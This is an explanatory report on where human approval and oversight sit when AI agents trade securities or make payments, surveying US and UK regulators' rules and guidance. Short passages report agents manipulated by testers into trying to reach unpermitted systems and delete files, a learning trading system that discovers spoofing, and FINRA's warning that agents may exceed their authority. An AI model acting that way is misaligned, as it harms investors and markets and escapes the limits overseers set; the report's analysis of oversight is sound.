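# Human-checkpoint requirements for AI agents that trade and make payments

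## What a human checkpoint is and where it can sit in a trade or payment

A human checkpoint is any point at which a person must or can approve, change or stop what an automated system does. Finance had such checkpoints long before it had artificial intelligence. For example, a bank clerk countersigns a large transfer, or a trader has to confirm an order after a warning that it looks ten times too big. AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, have made it an open question again where these checkpoints should be. In finance, those steps can include buying shares or paying a bill without human involvement.

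Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) gave the example of an agent that moves a customer's idle cash into higher-paying accounts, and reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers. By November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, saw firms moving from experiments to deployment. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulator worries most about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, on AI in retail finance, describes a shift from occasional, human-led activity to services that run continuously on the customer's behalf. Many existing safeguards are designed for a customer who is at a screen during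 the transaction.

### The path of an order

In *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, traces a purchase of 25 shares of a listed company, XYZ Inc., at $10 each. Suppose an AI agent places the order.

The customer, or the firm that runs the agent, first gives it a mandate, which is a recorded instruction with limits, for example, to invest up to $300 a month in large US companies. The agent reads prices and company news, chooses XYZ, and writes an order stating the account, the number of shares and the highest price it will pay. It then sends the order to the broker over a software connection.

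The broker reviews the order against its legal and compliance obligations and its own policies, and decides how to execute it. Software usually does all of this, as FINRA notes, so an ordinary retail order already passes through the broker without anyone looking at it. Some of the checks are pre-trade controls, which market-access rules require brokers to run before an order reaches a market. A control can end in a hard block, which rejects the order outright, or a soft block, which is a human checkpoint because it warns a person who may override it.

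The broker then fills the order itself or sends it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (an off-exchange venue where buyers and sellers meet) or a wholesale dealer, which may sell the shares from its own inventory. The trade executes when there is a seller for the order. If there are too few sellers, the order may fill only in part or not at all. The customer receives a confirmation showing 25 shares for $250. A clearing firm settles the trade, and the shares arrive in the customer's account within one business day. FINRA's *Are You Checking Your Trade Confirmations?* explains that such firms also hold the customer's cash and securities.

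A trade binds both sides once it executes, so the customer cannot use that business day to back out. Except in the narrow cases where an exchange cancels an obvious error, a customer who regrets buying shares can only sell them at whatever price the market then offers. A person who wants to prevent a bad trade therefore has to act before execution.

In a professional trading firm, more steps come before the order. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of market participants, describes a currency dealer that uses language models to turn news and central bank documents into signals. Other models use the signals to predict prices, and algorithms decide how, where and when to trade. Every trade must then pass automatic limits on price, size and position, which are kept outside the AI layer. Human traders supervise the whole process.

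### The path of a payment

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a consumer can already tell an agent to buy a specific product at or below a given price and leave it to work out how. If the consumer asks for a coffee machine for no more than £200, the agent searches the shops, compares offers, chooses a seller, accepts the seller's terms and hands over a payment credential, such as a card number or a code used in its place.

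The seller's payment provider passes the request to the customer's bank or card issuer, which checks for the customer's authorization, available funds and signs of fraud, then approves or declines within seconds. The institutions then exchange the payment details and work out who owes what (clearing), and money moves between them (settlement). A card payment typically settles a day or more after the purchase, and the customer can dispute the charge later. An instant bank transfer completes all these steps within seconds, and recovering the money then depends on a refund rule or the recipient's cooperation. Review after the payment is therefore much more useful for card payments than for instant transfers.

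In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, describes agents that compare options, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, too fast for users to follow easily. A person who approves only the payment does so after the agent has already accepted the terms, which may include a subscription.

### Where a person can stand

Both paths offer the same five positions, and they differ mainly in how much the person can still change.

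| Position | On the order path | On the payment path | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Signs off the agent, the securities it may trade and its limits | Signs off the payees, amounts and expiry date | Everything the agent will be able to do |
| Approval of a single action | Releases an order that waits at the agent's firm or at the broker | Releases a payment before the bank sends it | That order or payment |
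| Live watching | Follows orders and trades as they happen | Follows payments and fraud alerts | What the agent has yet to do |
| Stopping the system | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Withdraws the agent's credentials or freezes the account | Pending and future actions, but no completed ones |
| Review afterwards | Reads confirmations, statements and logs | Reads the transaction history and disputes errors | The limits for next time, and sometimes a refund |

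In pre-execution approval, a single order or payment waits until a person agrees to it. A kill switch stops a trading system but leaves completed trades in place. If it stops an agent that has bought one security in a pair but not yet sold the other, the owner ends up with a position nobody intended.

The table does not specify who the person is. It might be the customer, an employee of the firm that runs the agent, or someone at the broker or bank that receives the instruction. Each has different information. For example, the broker's staff can tell that an order is unusually large for the account, but they rarely know what the customer asked the agent to do. A rule that binds the broker creates a checkpoint there but does not give the customer a chance to review the order.

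### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Regulators use a second set of terms to describe how closely people are involved. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, set out the common forms of involvement in the June 2026 draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

Human-in-the-loop means a person approves every decision before it takes effect. On a trading desk, the agent drafts each order for a trader, who reads it and presses send. The FSB thinks this suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives a health insurance claim as an example.

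With human-on-the-loop, a person watches the agent and steps in periodically or when needed. For example, an agent might sell a large block of shares in small pieces over an afternoon while a trader watches the prices it gets and can pause the agent if those prices fall.

Under human-in-command, people set the agent's scope and limits but do not approve single actions. A firm's risk committee might let an agent quote prices in fifty corporate bonds, cap its position in each bond and its daily loss, and review the results every week without seeing individual quotes. The FSB draft links this form to highly autonomous systems such as AI agents.

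People use "human in the loop" more loosely than this, often for any arrangement that involves a person. On the strict definition, a firm that holds back only orders above $1 million has a human on the loop, not in it, plus an approval trigger, which is a condition that sends certain actions to a person before they take effect. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FSB's final text of October 2026 called for such triggers, set according to risk. Not all officials treat the strict form as the goal. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that Bank of England and FSB executives thought it more important to keep overall accountability.

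It also matters what the person in the loop approves. One large bank described in the FSB draft uses an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them, and the bank's analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year with its help. The analysts are in the loop for the rules but not for individual payments, since nobody could approve each of the millions that pass through the bank every day.

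The same boundary separates two levels on a five-level scale of agent autonomy, which Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises from work by UK regulators. An "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves execution to the user. An "operator", the next level up, completes a bounded task from start to finish once it has authority. Most systems in use when the scale appeared were at one of these two levels, so the current question for many firms is whether to give up approval before execution.

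### How an AI agent differs from a trading algorithm

A trading algorithm decides the timing, price or size of orders by rules or models fixed before it runs. One common type aims for the day's volume-weighted average price by splitting a large order into slices and sending them out as trading volume allows. A firm can feed AI forecasts of price and volume into such an algorithm and leave the slicing to ordinary code. FMSB gives this as an example of AI with limited scope. The software can take only a few actions, all known to the firm, however good the forecast is.

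An AI agent starts from a goal. If it is told to cut a portfolio's exposure to oil by Friday at low cost, it has to interpret "exposure", choose which data and tools to use, and decide between selling shares and buying a hedge. It may take different steps if it gets the same instruction next week. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's Greg Ruppert defines AI agents by their lack of predefined rules or programmed logic. The types he says brokers are beginning to explore include agents that analyse the market, generate a strategy and execute the trades.

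Some trading systems are only partly like agents. FMSB discusses bond-dealing systems that learn by trial and error from their own trades and adjust their quotes with little human input. They adapt as an agent does, but they choose from a handful of quoting actions and cannot seek out new tools.

Rules for algorithmic trading developed around software that a firm tests, releases and then runs unchanged until the next version. AI agents do not fit this pattern well. FMSB says validation should show, at a minimum, that a model gives the same output under equivalent conditions, but the FSB draft warns that a small change in wording can significantly alter a language model's output. A tester also has to judge whether each step the agent took was appropriate, not only whether it reached the goal. An outside supplier may also change the underlying model without adequate notice, so that the system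 in use is no longer the one the firm tested, even though the firm has released nothing.

Letting agents choose their tools creates risks beyond the orders they place. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts an FSB case study in which testers at a large life insurer could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Pre-trade controls would not catch such actions at any firm, because they check only orders.

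FMSB is less concerned. It holds that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than from the AI technique, and that existing limits cap the damage. That is surely right for a single bad order, because a limit on price or size works the same way whatever software wrote the order. The argument is weaker for a series of orders that each pass every limit but together do something wrong. FMSB gives the example of a learning system that discovers it gets better trades by placing large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancelling them. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, and nobody would have designed the system to do it. FMSB accepts that this much autonomy would make it hard to say how a firm should test the system or whether its controls are reasonably designed. It saw no fully autonomous trading in wholesale markets in February 2026.

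### Which texts bind and which only advise

Documents that call for human oversight carry very different consequences for firms that ignore them. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Statutes tend to be general, and agencies fill in the detail with binding rules. A firm that breaks a binding rule, such as the EU regulation on algorithmic trading controls known as RTS 6, can be fined or lose its licence even if no customer lost money.

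Supervisory guidance explains how an authority interprets its rules or what it regards as sound management. An example is the US banking agencies' guidance on model risk, long known as SR 11-7 and revised in April 2026 as SR 26-2. A firm does not break the law just by departing from guidance, but an examiner will want to know what it did instead, and a poor answer may help to show that the firm breached the underlying rule. An examination priority is a subject that examiners have announced they will look at, usually in the coming year. It adds no duty, but firms can see from it which of their existing duties examiners plan to check.

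A sound practice is a non-binding recommendation from an international body. DIGIT reports that the FSB's twelve sound practices are voluntary. A firm that follows them must still comply with local law.

The bodies that issue these texts have unequal powers. FINRA is unusual among them because it is a not-for-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for its member brokers under a federal agency's oversight, as its *BrokerCheck FAQ* explains.

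| Body | What it does | Strongest instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Regulates US securities markets | Binding rules |
| FINRA | Regulates US brokerage firms under the SEC | Rules that bind its members |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Regulates US futures and other derivatives markets | Binding rules |
| US banking agencies (chiefly the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC) | Supervise US banks | Binding rules |
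| FCA | Regulates the conduct of UK financial firms and markets | Binding rules |
| Bank of England | Supervises UK banks and major payment systems | Binding rules |
| European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | Coordinates securities regulation across the EU | Draft standards that bind once the European Commission adopts them |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Acts as Singapore's central bank and financial regulator | Binding regulations and notices |
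| Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) | Regulates Hong Kong's securities and futures markets | Binding rules |
| FSB | Coordinates financial authorities internationally | Recommendations |
| International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) | Brings together the world's securities regulators | Recommendations |

One document can cover both guidance and legal requirements. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance because it sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. But Albu reports that some agent products may need FCA authorisation at launch, which is a statutory requirement. A company that treated the whole document as advice could end up running a regulated business without permission.

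## Which requirements apply in the United States

In the United States, a firm's duties depend on its registrations and what it trades, and hardly at all on the technology it uses. Suppose a financial group's agent manages a client's portfolio and sells $2 million of shares, buys Treasury futures, and moves cash to cover the margin (the deposit a futures position requires). The share sale falls under the SEC's rules, and also under FINRA's if a broker-dealer (the US legal term for a brokerage firm) handles it. The futures purchase falls under the rules of the CFTC and the futures exchange. A banking agency supervises the bank that sends the cash. If the group charges a fee for managing the portfolio, it also owes the client the duties of an investment adviser.

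The group's compliance staff therefore have to identify which registered firm carries out each of the agent's actions, and for whose account. Few of the rules they find will mention AI. The main US rules require firms to supervise their trading, but once the client has given written authority, they do not require a person to approve each order before it goes out. One FINRA rule requires written approval of certain orders soon after a broker enters them.

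### Broker-dealers and the supervision rule

FINRA Rule 3110 requires every broker-dealer to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the securities laws and FINRA's rules. The firm must have written procedures and must put a registered principal (a manager who has passed a qualifying exam) in charge of each type of business. Because the system only has to be reasonably designed, one bad trade does not prove a breach, but a firm that never considered how its agent might go wrong would find it hard to meet the standard.

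The most important part of the rule for an agent that trades requires a registered principal to review all of the firm's securities transactions, and the firm must have written evidence of the review. The principal does not have to approve each order, because the rule does not require the review to come before execution. A supplementary note also lets firms base the review on risk, so the principal need not study each trade in detail. For example, if an agent places 4,000 orders on Tuesday, software can pick out the 60 that were largest for their accounts or involved unfamiliar securities, and the principal can review those on Wednesday morning.

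FINRA wrote Rule 3110 for the supervision of people. It refers to "associated persons", and a firm cannot register or discipline software. FINRA's *GenAI*, the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report, treats AI as a tool, so the rules apply as they would to any other technology. The people who deploy the agent, and their supervisors, are therefore responsible for what it does. FINRA also anticipates firms using generative AI in the supervisory system itself, for example to choose the 60 trades. It suggests that the firm's procedures may then consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

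FINRA Rule 1220 also requires anyone at a broker-dealer who is primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares to register as a securities trader, along with whoever supervises that work day to day. The definition of such a strategy covers automated systems that generate orders, so it would seem to include an agent that chooses shares and sends orders. It is less clear who has "modified" a strategy that the agent developed itself, so a cautious firm would assign that responsibility to someone before launch.

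Rule 3260 comes closest to requiring approval of single actions. It applies when a broker uses its own discretion in a customer's account. The customer must first authorise this in writing and name the individual or individuals who will exercise the discretion, and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm must then approve each discretionary order "promptly in writing" and review the account often enough to detect excessive trading. "Promptly" allows approval after the order has gone out, so the rule does not require approval before execution. Because every discretionary order needs approval, a firm whose agent trades all day could still have to sign a large number of them.

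The rule makes an exception for discretion over price and timing alone. If a customer orders 500 shares of one company, the broker's software may choose when to buy them that day without triggering the rule. Most trading algorithms that execute customers' orders fit within this exception, but an agent that decides which company's shares to buy does not. The requirement to name an individual is also hard to apply to agents, and the safest course is to name a person and treat the agent as that person's tool.

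Broker-dealers with market access must also comply with SEC Rule 15c3-5, which requires automatic limits on orders.

### What FINRA has said about agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, was the first of its annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise in *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The first risk FINRA lists is agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval". FINRA also warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user intended, that its multi-step reasoning may be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead it to pursue results that harm investors or markets.

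FINRA uses very gentle language in asking firms to address these risks. Firms exploring agents "may wish to consider" whether the agents' autonomy raises new regulatory, supervisory or operational issues. Agents may then need supervisory processes specific to their type and scope, and the considerations "may include" where to have "human in the loop" oversight. FINRA also lists monitoring what systems and data an agent can reach, tracking its actions, and restricting its behaviour.

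This wording does not require pre-execution approval, set an order size above which a person must step in, or define "human in the loop." Elsewhere in the text, FINRA uses the phrase for reviews of a model's output that include regular checks for errors or bias, which is closer to what the FSB calls human-on-the-loop. A firm that samples its agent's decisions every day could reasonably say that it has the oversight FINRA had in mind, but a firm with no human checkpoint would have more trouble saying so, because FINRA asks where oversight should go and so assumes there is some.

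DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, thinks FINRA expects at least some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both, to show that a firm's written procedures are reasonably designed for generative AI. FINRA's wording is weaker, but DLA Piper's reading seems right as a prediction of how an examination would go. FINRA describes its annual report as a resource or library of information for firms, so an examiner who found an agent trading customers' money without human oversight would have to rely on Rule 3110. The report would still weaken the firm's defence, because FINRA had warned of this risk.

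FINRA followed the report with a post by Greg Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer, on January 27, 2026 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). Ruppert explains that ordinary supervision may not suit agents because they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may also lack the transparency and predictability that supervisors usually take for granted. For example, a new employee at a broker would probably sense that a sudden order for a retired client's entire savings was odd, even if no procedure mentioned it, but an agent may not notice.

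The post describes agents that execute trades "with varying levels of human oversight" but doesn't specify which level is enough. According to its disclaimer, it creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. Ruppert invited firms to talk to FINRA as their plans develop and said that these conversations would inform future guidance. That invitation is probably the most useful part of the post for a firm unsure whether reviewing trades the next day is adequate. The report is annual, so firms should also check each new edition for changes in the wording on agents.

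### Investment advisers and the SEC

The SEC regulates larger investment advisers directly, while states regulate most of the smaller ones. FINRA has no role unless the firm is also a broker-dealer. An adviser is a fiduciary under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and must act in its clients' best interest. SEC Rule 206(4)-7 also requires advisers to adopt written compliance policies, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. Neither the duty nor the rule refers to AI or requires anyone to approve individual trades. A client can authorize an adviser to trade without asking first, as millions of clients have done.

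In 2017, the SEC's staff issued guidance on robo-advisers, which are online services that manage portfolios by algorithm. The staff suggested that these firms tell clients how much humans are involved in managing their accounts, for example that employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account. The staff thus treated human-on-the-loop oversight as acceptable, provided that clients knew about it. But they were writing about software that mostly sorted people into ready-made portfolios, so the guidance is weak evidence that they would accept the same arrangement for an agent that devises its own trades.

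An adviser's statements to clients about oversight can also bind it. If its brochure promises that a portfolio manager reviews every trade, but the manager sees only a weekly summary, the promise is false and the SEC can treat it as a violation of the Investment Advisers Act. In March 2024, the SEC fined two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. The same provisions apply to a firm that exaggerates its human oversight, so compliance staff should check that any claim of a "human in the loop" is true before it reaches a client.

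The SEC has once proposed a rule for this kind of technology. The 2023 proposal would have required broker-dealers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive tools they use with investors, such as an app that nudges customers to trade because the firm earns more when they do. It would not have required human approval of trades, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

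A replacement is unlikely soon. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported in October that the head of the SEC's investment management division had told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. The SEC's examination priorities for the 2026 fiscal year already included whether firms have adequate policies to monitor and supervise their use of AI, including in trading. Shaw's *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, published in August 2026, said that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight, even though they were using AI more than ever. An adviser that uses an agent therefore needs a document that states who watches it, how often, and what that person can stop.

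### Futures and other derivatives

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed requiring live human monitoring of trading algorithms, but it never adopted the rule. The proposal, Regulation AT, covered firms whose software decides whether, when or how to place futures orders. These firms would have had to test their systems and limit the size, price and frequency of their orders. They would also have needed procedures to ensure that qualified staff watched each system continuously while it traded, with the authority to switch it off and cancel its orders. An order would have fallen outside the definition of algorithmic trading only if a person had entered every detail by hand, so an order that an agent wrote and a trader merely approved would probably still have counted as algorithmic.

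The industry objected most strongly to a different part of the proposal, which would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret. A revised version in 2016 covered fewer firms and gave the government less access to source code, but opponents still objected. The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020.

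In its place, the CFTC adopted three electronic trading risk principles in December 2020. They bind the exchanges, not the firms that trade on them:

- An exchange must have rules for its participants that prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies from electronic trading.
- It must put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls.
- It must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption, and then explain the cause and the remedy.

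The principles rely on automatic controls at the exchange. Regulation AT would also have required trading firms to have qualified staff watching at all times, but that duty was dropped with the proposal. Exchange controls suit algorithms whose worst failures are floods of orders or wild prices, since an exchange can detect those without knowing anything about the firm. They suit agents less well, because an exchange cannot tell when an agent has misunderstood its instructions and is slowly buying the wrong contract at sensible prices.

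CFTC Rule 166.3 requires registered futures firms to supervise diligently how their people handle customers' accounts. Under Rule 166.2, a futures broker may trade for a customer only if the customer has approved the particular contract and quantity or has authorised the broker in writing to trade without seeking approval each time. Exchanges add their own conditions. For example, CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, requires each electronic order to carry an identifier for the person who entered it or, for an automated system, the person or team that operates it.

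The CFTC returned to the subject in September 2026, when it announced a series of public forums on financial technology. The first, on 28 October, was on AI and "agentic finance". One of its two sessions covered whether and how the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) noted that the agenda listed discussion topics and contained no proposals.

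CFTC chairman Michael Selig said that the current framework assumes regulators can identify every participant and the role it plays, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Agents that hold assets and trade for their users make this harder. Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, locking up some of the cryptocurrency to help run the network in return for a reward, and spends the reward on groceries. He asked whether the developer would have to register, who would be responsible for what the refrigerator does, and how a regulator would find the customer behind its trades.

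Under existing CFTC rules, whether the developer of a trading agent must register depends partly on whether a human approves the trades. People who give futures advice for pay generally have to register as commodity trading advisors. One exemption covers those who neither tailor their advice to individual clients nor "direct" their accounts. The CFTC defines directing an account as having authority to trade it without the client's specific authorisation. A developer whose agent asks before each trade therefore has a better claim to the exemption than one whose agent trades without asking. No rule requires the developer to include an approval step, but leaving it out may create a duty to register. The CFTC has yet to settle whether a company that only supplies software has any authority over the account.

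Selig also said that agents might give small traders and businesses risk management that only institutions can now afford. According to EconoTimes, the dangers he mentioned included that agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, that agents built on similar models might trade in correlated ways, and that their speed could complicate surveillance. Having a human approve each order would do little about correlated trading, because each reviewer sees only one firm's orders and each order may look sensible on its own.

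It is uncertain whether any of this will lead to a rule. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that Selig promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks and asked the industry for its views. Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* is less definite than its headline. In the story, Selig indicated that the CFTC may write new rules as AI moves into trading and financial advice, and said the agency was already meeting firms that want to build AI models into advisory software and exchange functions. Given what happened to Regulation AT, a firm would be unwise to plan around a rule the CFTC has not yet proposed, but its 2015 text is a good guide to what a stricter regulator would ask for.

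### Banks

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking agencies replaced the detailed guidance for banks on model risk that had been in force since 2011. Model risk is the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve issued the new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), as letter SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in a bulletin.

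The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank uses a conventional statistical model to forecast next week's cash needs, and an agent to read the forecast, decide how much to borrow and place the order. The guidance would cover the model but not the agent, which is the part that can commit the bank's money.

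The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but no bank has to follow it, even where it applies. The OCC (2026) announced that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under rules adopted in 2021, examiners also do not criticise a bank merely for departing from the agencies' other supervisory guidance.

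Banks still face limits on how they use agents. The accounting firm KPMG notes that the agencies can act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell adds that the agencies recommend that banks use their broader risk management and governance to decide what controls an excluded tool needs. In the treasury example, the bank would still have to decide who may authorise borrowing, up to what amount, and how it would notice a mistake, but the guidance no longer covers how to test the software that now makes the decision.

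The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including agents. Such a request imposes no duties, although it often comes before new guidance. As of 9 July, the consultancy CRA still described it as planned (*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that questions about AI had already become part of routine bank examinations. By September, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), the agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

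In the autumn of 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC (2026) refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term it takes from an executive order published on 2 October. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it covers payments and market activities as well as lending, fraud detection and customer service. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Higher-consequence uses "may warrant" tighter limits on autonomy, more independent validation and "more direct human oversight".

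The OCC suggests that banks classify an agent by its potential consequences, how much decision-making the bank has handed over to it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write internal drafts. This is close to FMSB's view that risk comes from the task and not from the technique. It fits poorly with the April guidance, which sets its scope by technique and would exclude the rules-based agent as too simple and many sophisticated agents as too new.

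Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls are one of the framework's sixteen components. The OCC lists them among the controls that may prevent an agent's unsafe actions, and also among the ways to establish who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. A bank that has a payments clerk approve an agent's transfers should therefore be ready to explain whether the clerk could actually have stopped a bad transfer, and who is responsible if the clerk did not.

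The framework describes what examiners may look at and does not require banks to do anything. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for it. The OCC expects to revise the document regularly. Examiners can still criticise a bank for weak controls under the ordinary standards of safe and sound banking, and banks can now see which weaknesses examiners are likely to look for. A sensible bank will assign its trading and payment agents to risk tiers before an examiner does.

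State agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks, usually alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), the states' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, which examiners may use. A state-chartered bank well below the $30 billion mark can thus still face detailed questions about its AI.

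### Where approval of single actions is required

The last column of the table shows whether a person must approve a particular order or payment. A "no" does not excuse a firm from supervising the agent in other ways.

| Regulator | Text | Legal force | Must a person approve single actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Rule 3110 on supervision | Binding on broker-dealers | No. A principal must review transactions, but can do so by risk and after execution |
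| FINRA | Rule 3260 on discretionary accounts | Binding on broker-dealers | Yes, for orders at the broker's discretion, but approval can come shortly after entry |
| FINRA | 2026 oversight report and January 2026 post | No new duties | No. Firms may consider where to have human oversight |
| SEC | Advisers Act and Rule 206(4)-7 | Binding on investment advisers | No |
| SEC staff | 2017 guidance on robo-advisers | Guidance | No. Firms should tell clients how far humans are involved |
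| CFTC | Rule 166.2 on authority to trade | Binding on futures brokers | Yes, by the customer, unless the customer has given written authority to trade without it |
| CFTC | Rule 166.3 on supervision | Binding on registered firms | No |
| CFTC | Regulation AT | None (withdrawn in 2020) | No. It would have required continuous monitoring by staff |
| CFTC | Electronic trading risk principles | Binding on exchanges | No |
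| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | 2026 model risk guidance | Guidance without enforceable standards, which excludes agents | No |
| OCC | 2026 framework for examiners | Guidance to examiners | No. Riskier uses "may warrant" more direct human oversight |

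## Which requirements apply in the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore and Hong Kong

Suppose a wealth manager with clients in London, Paris, Singapore and Hong Kong uses one AI agent to rebalance their portfolios, buying and selling funds to keep each client's mix of shares and bonds on target. None of the four jurisdictions requires a person to approve each trade, as long as the client has agreed to let the firm trade without asking. They differ in who is responsible for the agent's mistakes and in how much of what their regulators have published about AI is binding.

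### Named managers and good outcomes in the UK

In the UK, the FCA can punish individual managers as well as the firm. The Senior Managers Regime covers banks, insurers and most other firms that the FCA authorises. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval to take the job and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban the manager, but it has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

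The regime does not require managers to approve trades. Suppose the agent misreads a fund's currency one night and sells too much of the fund for 900 clients. The FCA would want to know what limits the manager had agreed to, what reports reached her and how quickly her staff could have paused the agent. If she settled those points before launch, she has a reasonable defence even if nobody reviewed the trades, though her defence is weaker if she relied on a clerk to click through 900 approvals at midnight.

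According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even where the firm has outsourced the system. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* says the FCA has also consulted on a specific responsibility for AI that a firm would have to assign to a senior manager. Without such a requirement, the wealth manager must decide for itself whether the head of investment, technology or operations is responsible for its agent. It should record the decision, because an agent that both picks funds and sends orders can easily end up with none of them responsible for it.

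The regime also requires a firm to certify as fit and proper any employee below the top managers who approves the launch of a trading algorithm or a material change to one. It is hard to say what counts as a material change to an agent, particularly when a supplier updates the underlying model.

When the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime expanded to most FCA-regulated firms in December 2019, it did not include specialist payment and e-money companies. An agent that only makes payments may therefore belong to a firm with no senior manager as the regime defines the role.

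The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. It does not protect professional clients, so it matters to the wealth manager but hardly at all to a dealer that trades only with banks and hedge funds.

The Duty does not require a person to approve each trade, and such approval does not guarantee compliance. If the wealth manager could have foreseen that its agent might confuse two currencies and did nothing to catch the mistake, a clerk's approval of the trade would not excuse the firm. A firm with good automatic checks and a fast way to remedy harm to customers might comply without any approval step. The firm must still know how its customers are faring, so someone needs to review the agent's results across all of them, including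 those who never complain.

### The Mills Review

In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, the first long official study of how these two regimes apply to AI agents. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. He drew on 140 written submissions, meetings and consumer research. His recommendations are not binding, and the FCA's board and executives decide which to adopt.

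Mills sorts AI systems into five levels by what is left for the person to do:

| Person's role | What the AI does | Example in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products as the user refines the search |
| Consultant | Takes the lead and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences |
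| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, with a person's sign-off on key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Carries out approved actions and logs them for review |

The names on this scale describe the person, but on the scale that Digital Watch summarised, "operator" is a type of agent that completes tasks by itself. A compliance officer who reads that a system is "at operator level" should check which scale the writer is using.

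Mills finds that the existing rules work well at the first three levels and come under strain at the last two. The strain starts while a person still gives approval, because the approver signs off only the key steps and the result depends heavily on permissions and safeguards that someone set earlier. A portfolio manager who approves a list of 400 trades has not compared the funds, read the prices or considered the alternatives. If one trade is wrong, it is hard to say whether the fault lies with her, the colleague who set the agent's limits, or the company that supplied the model.

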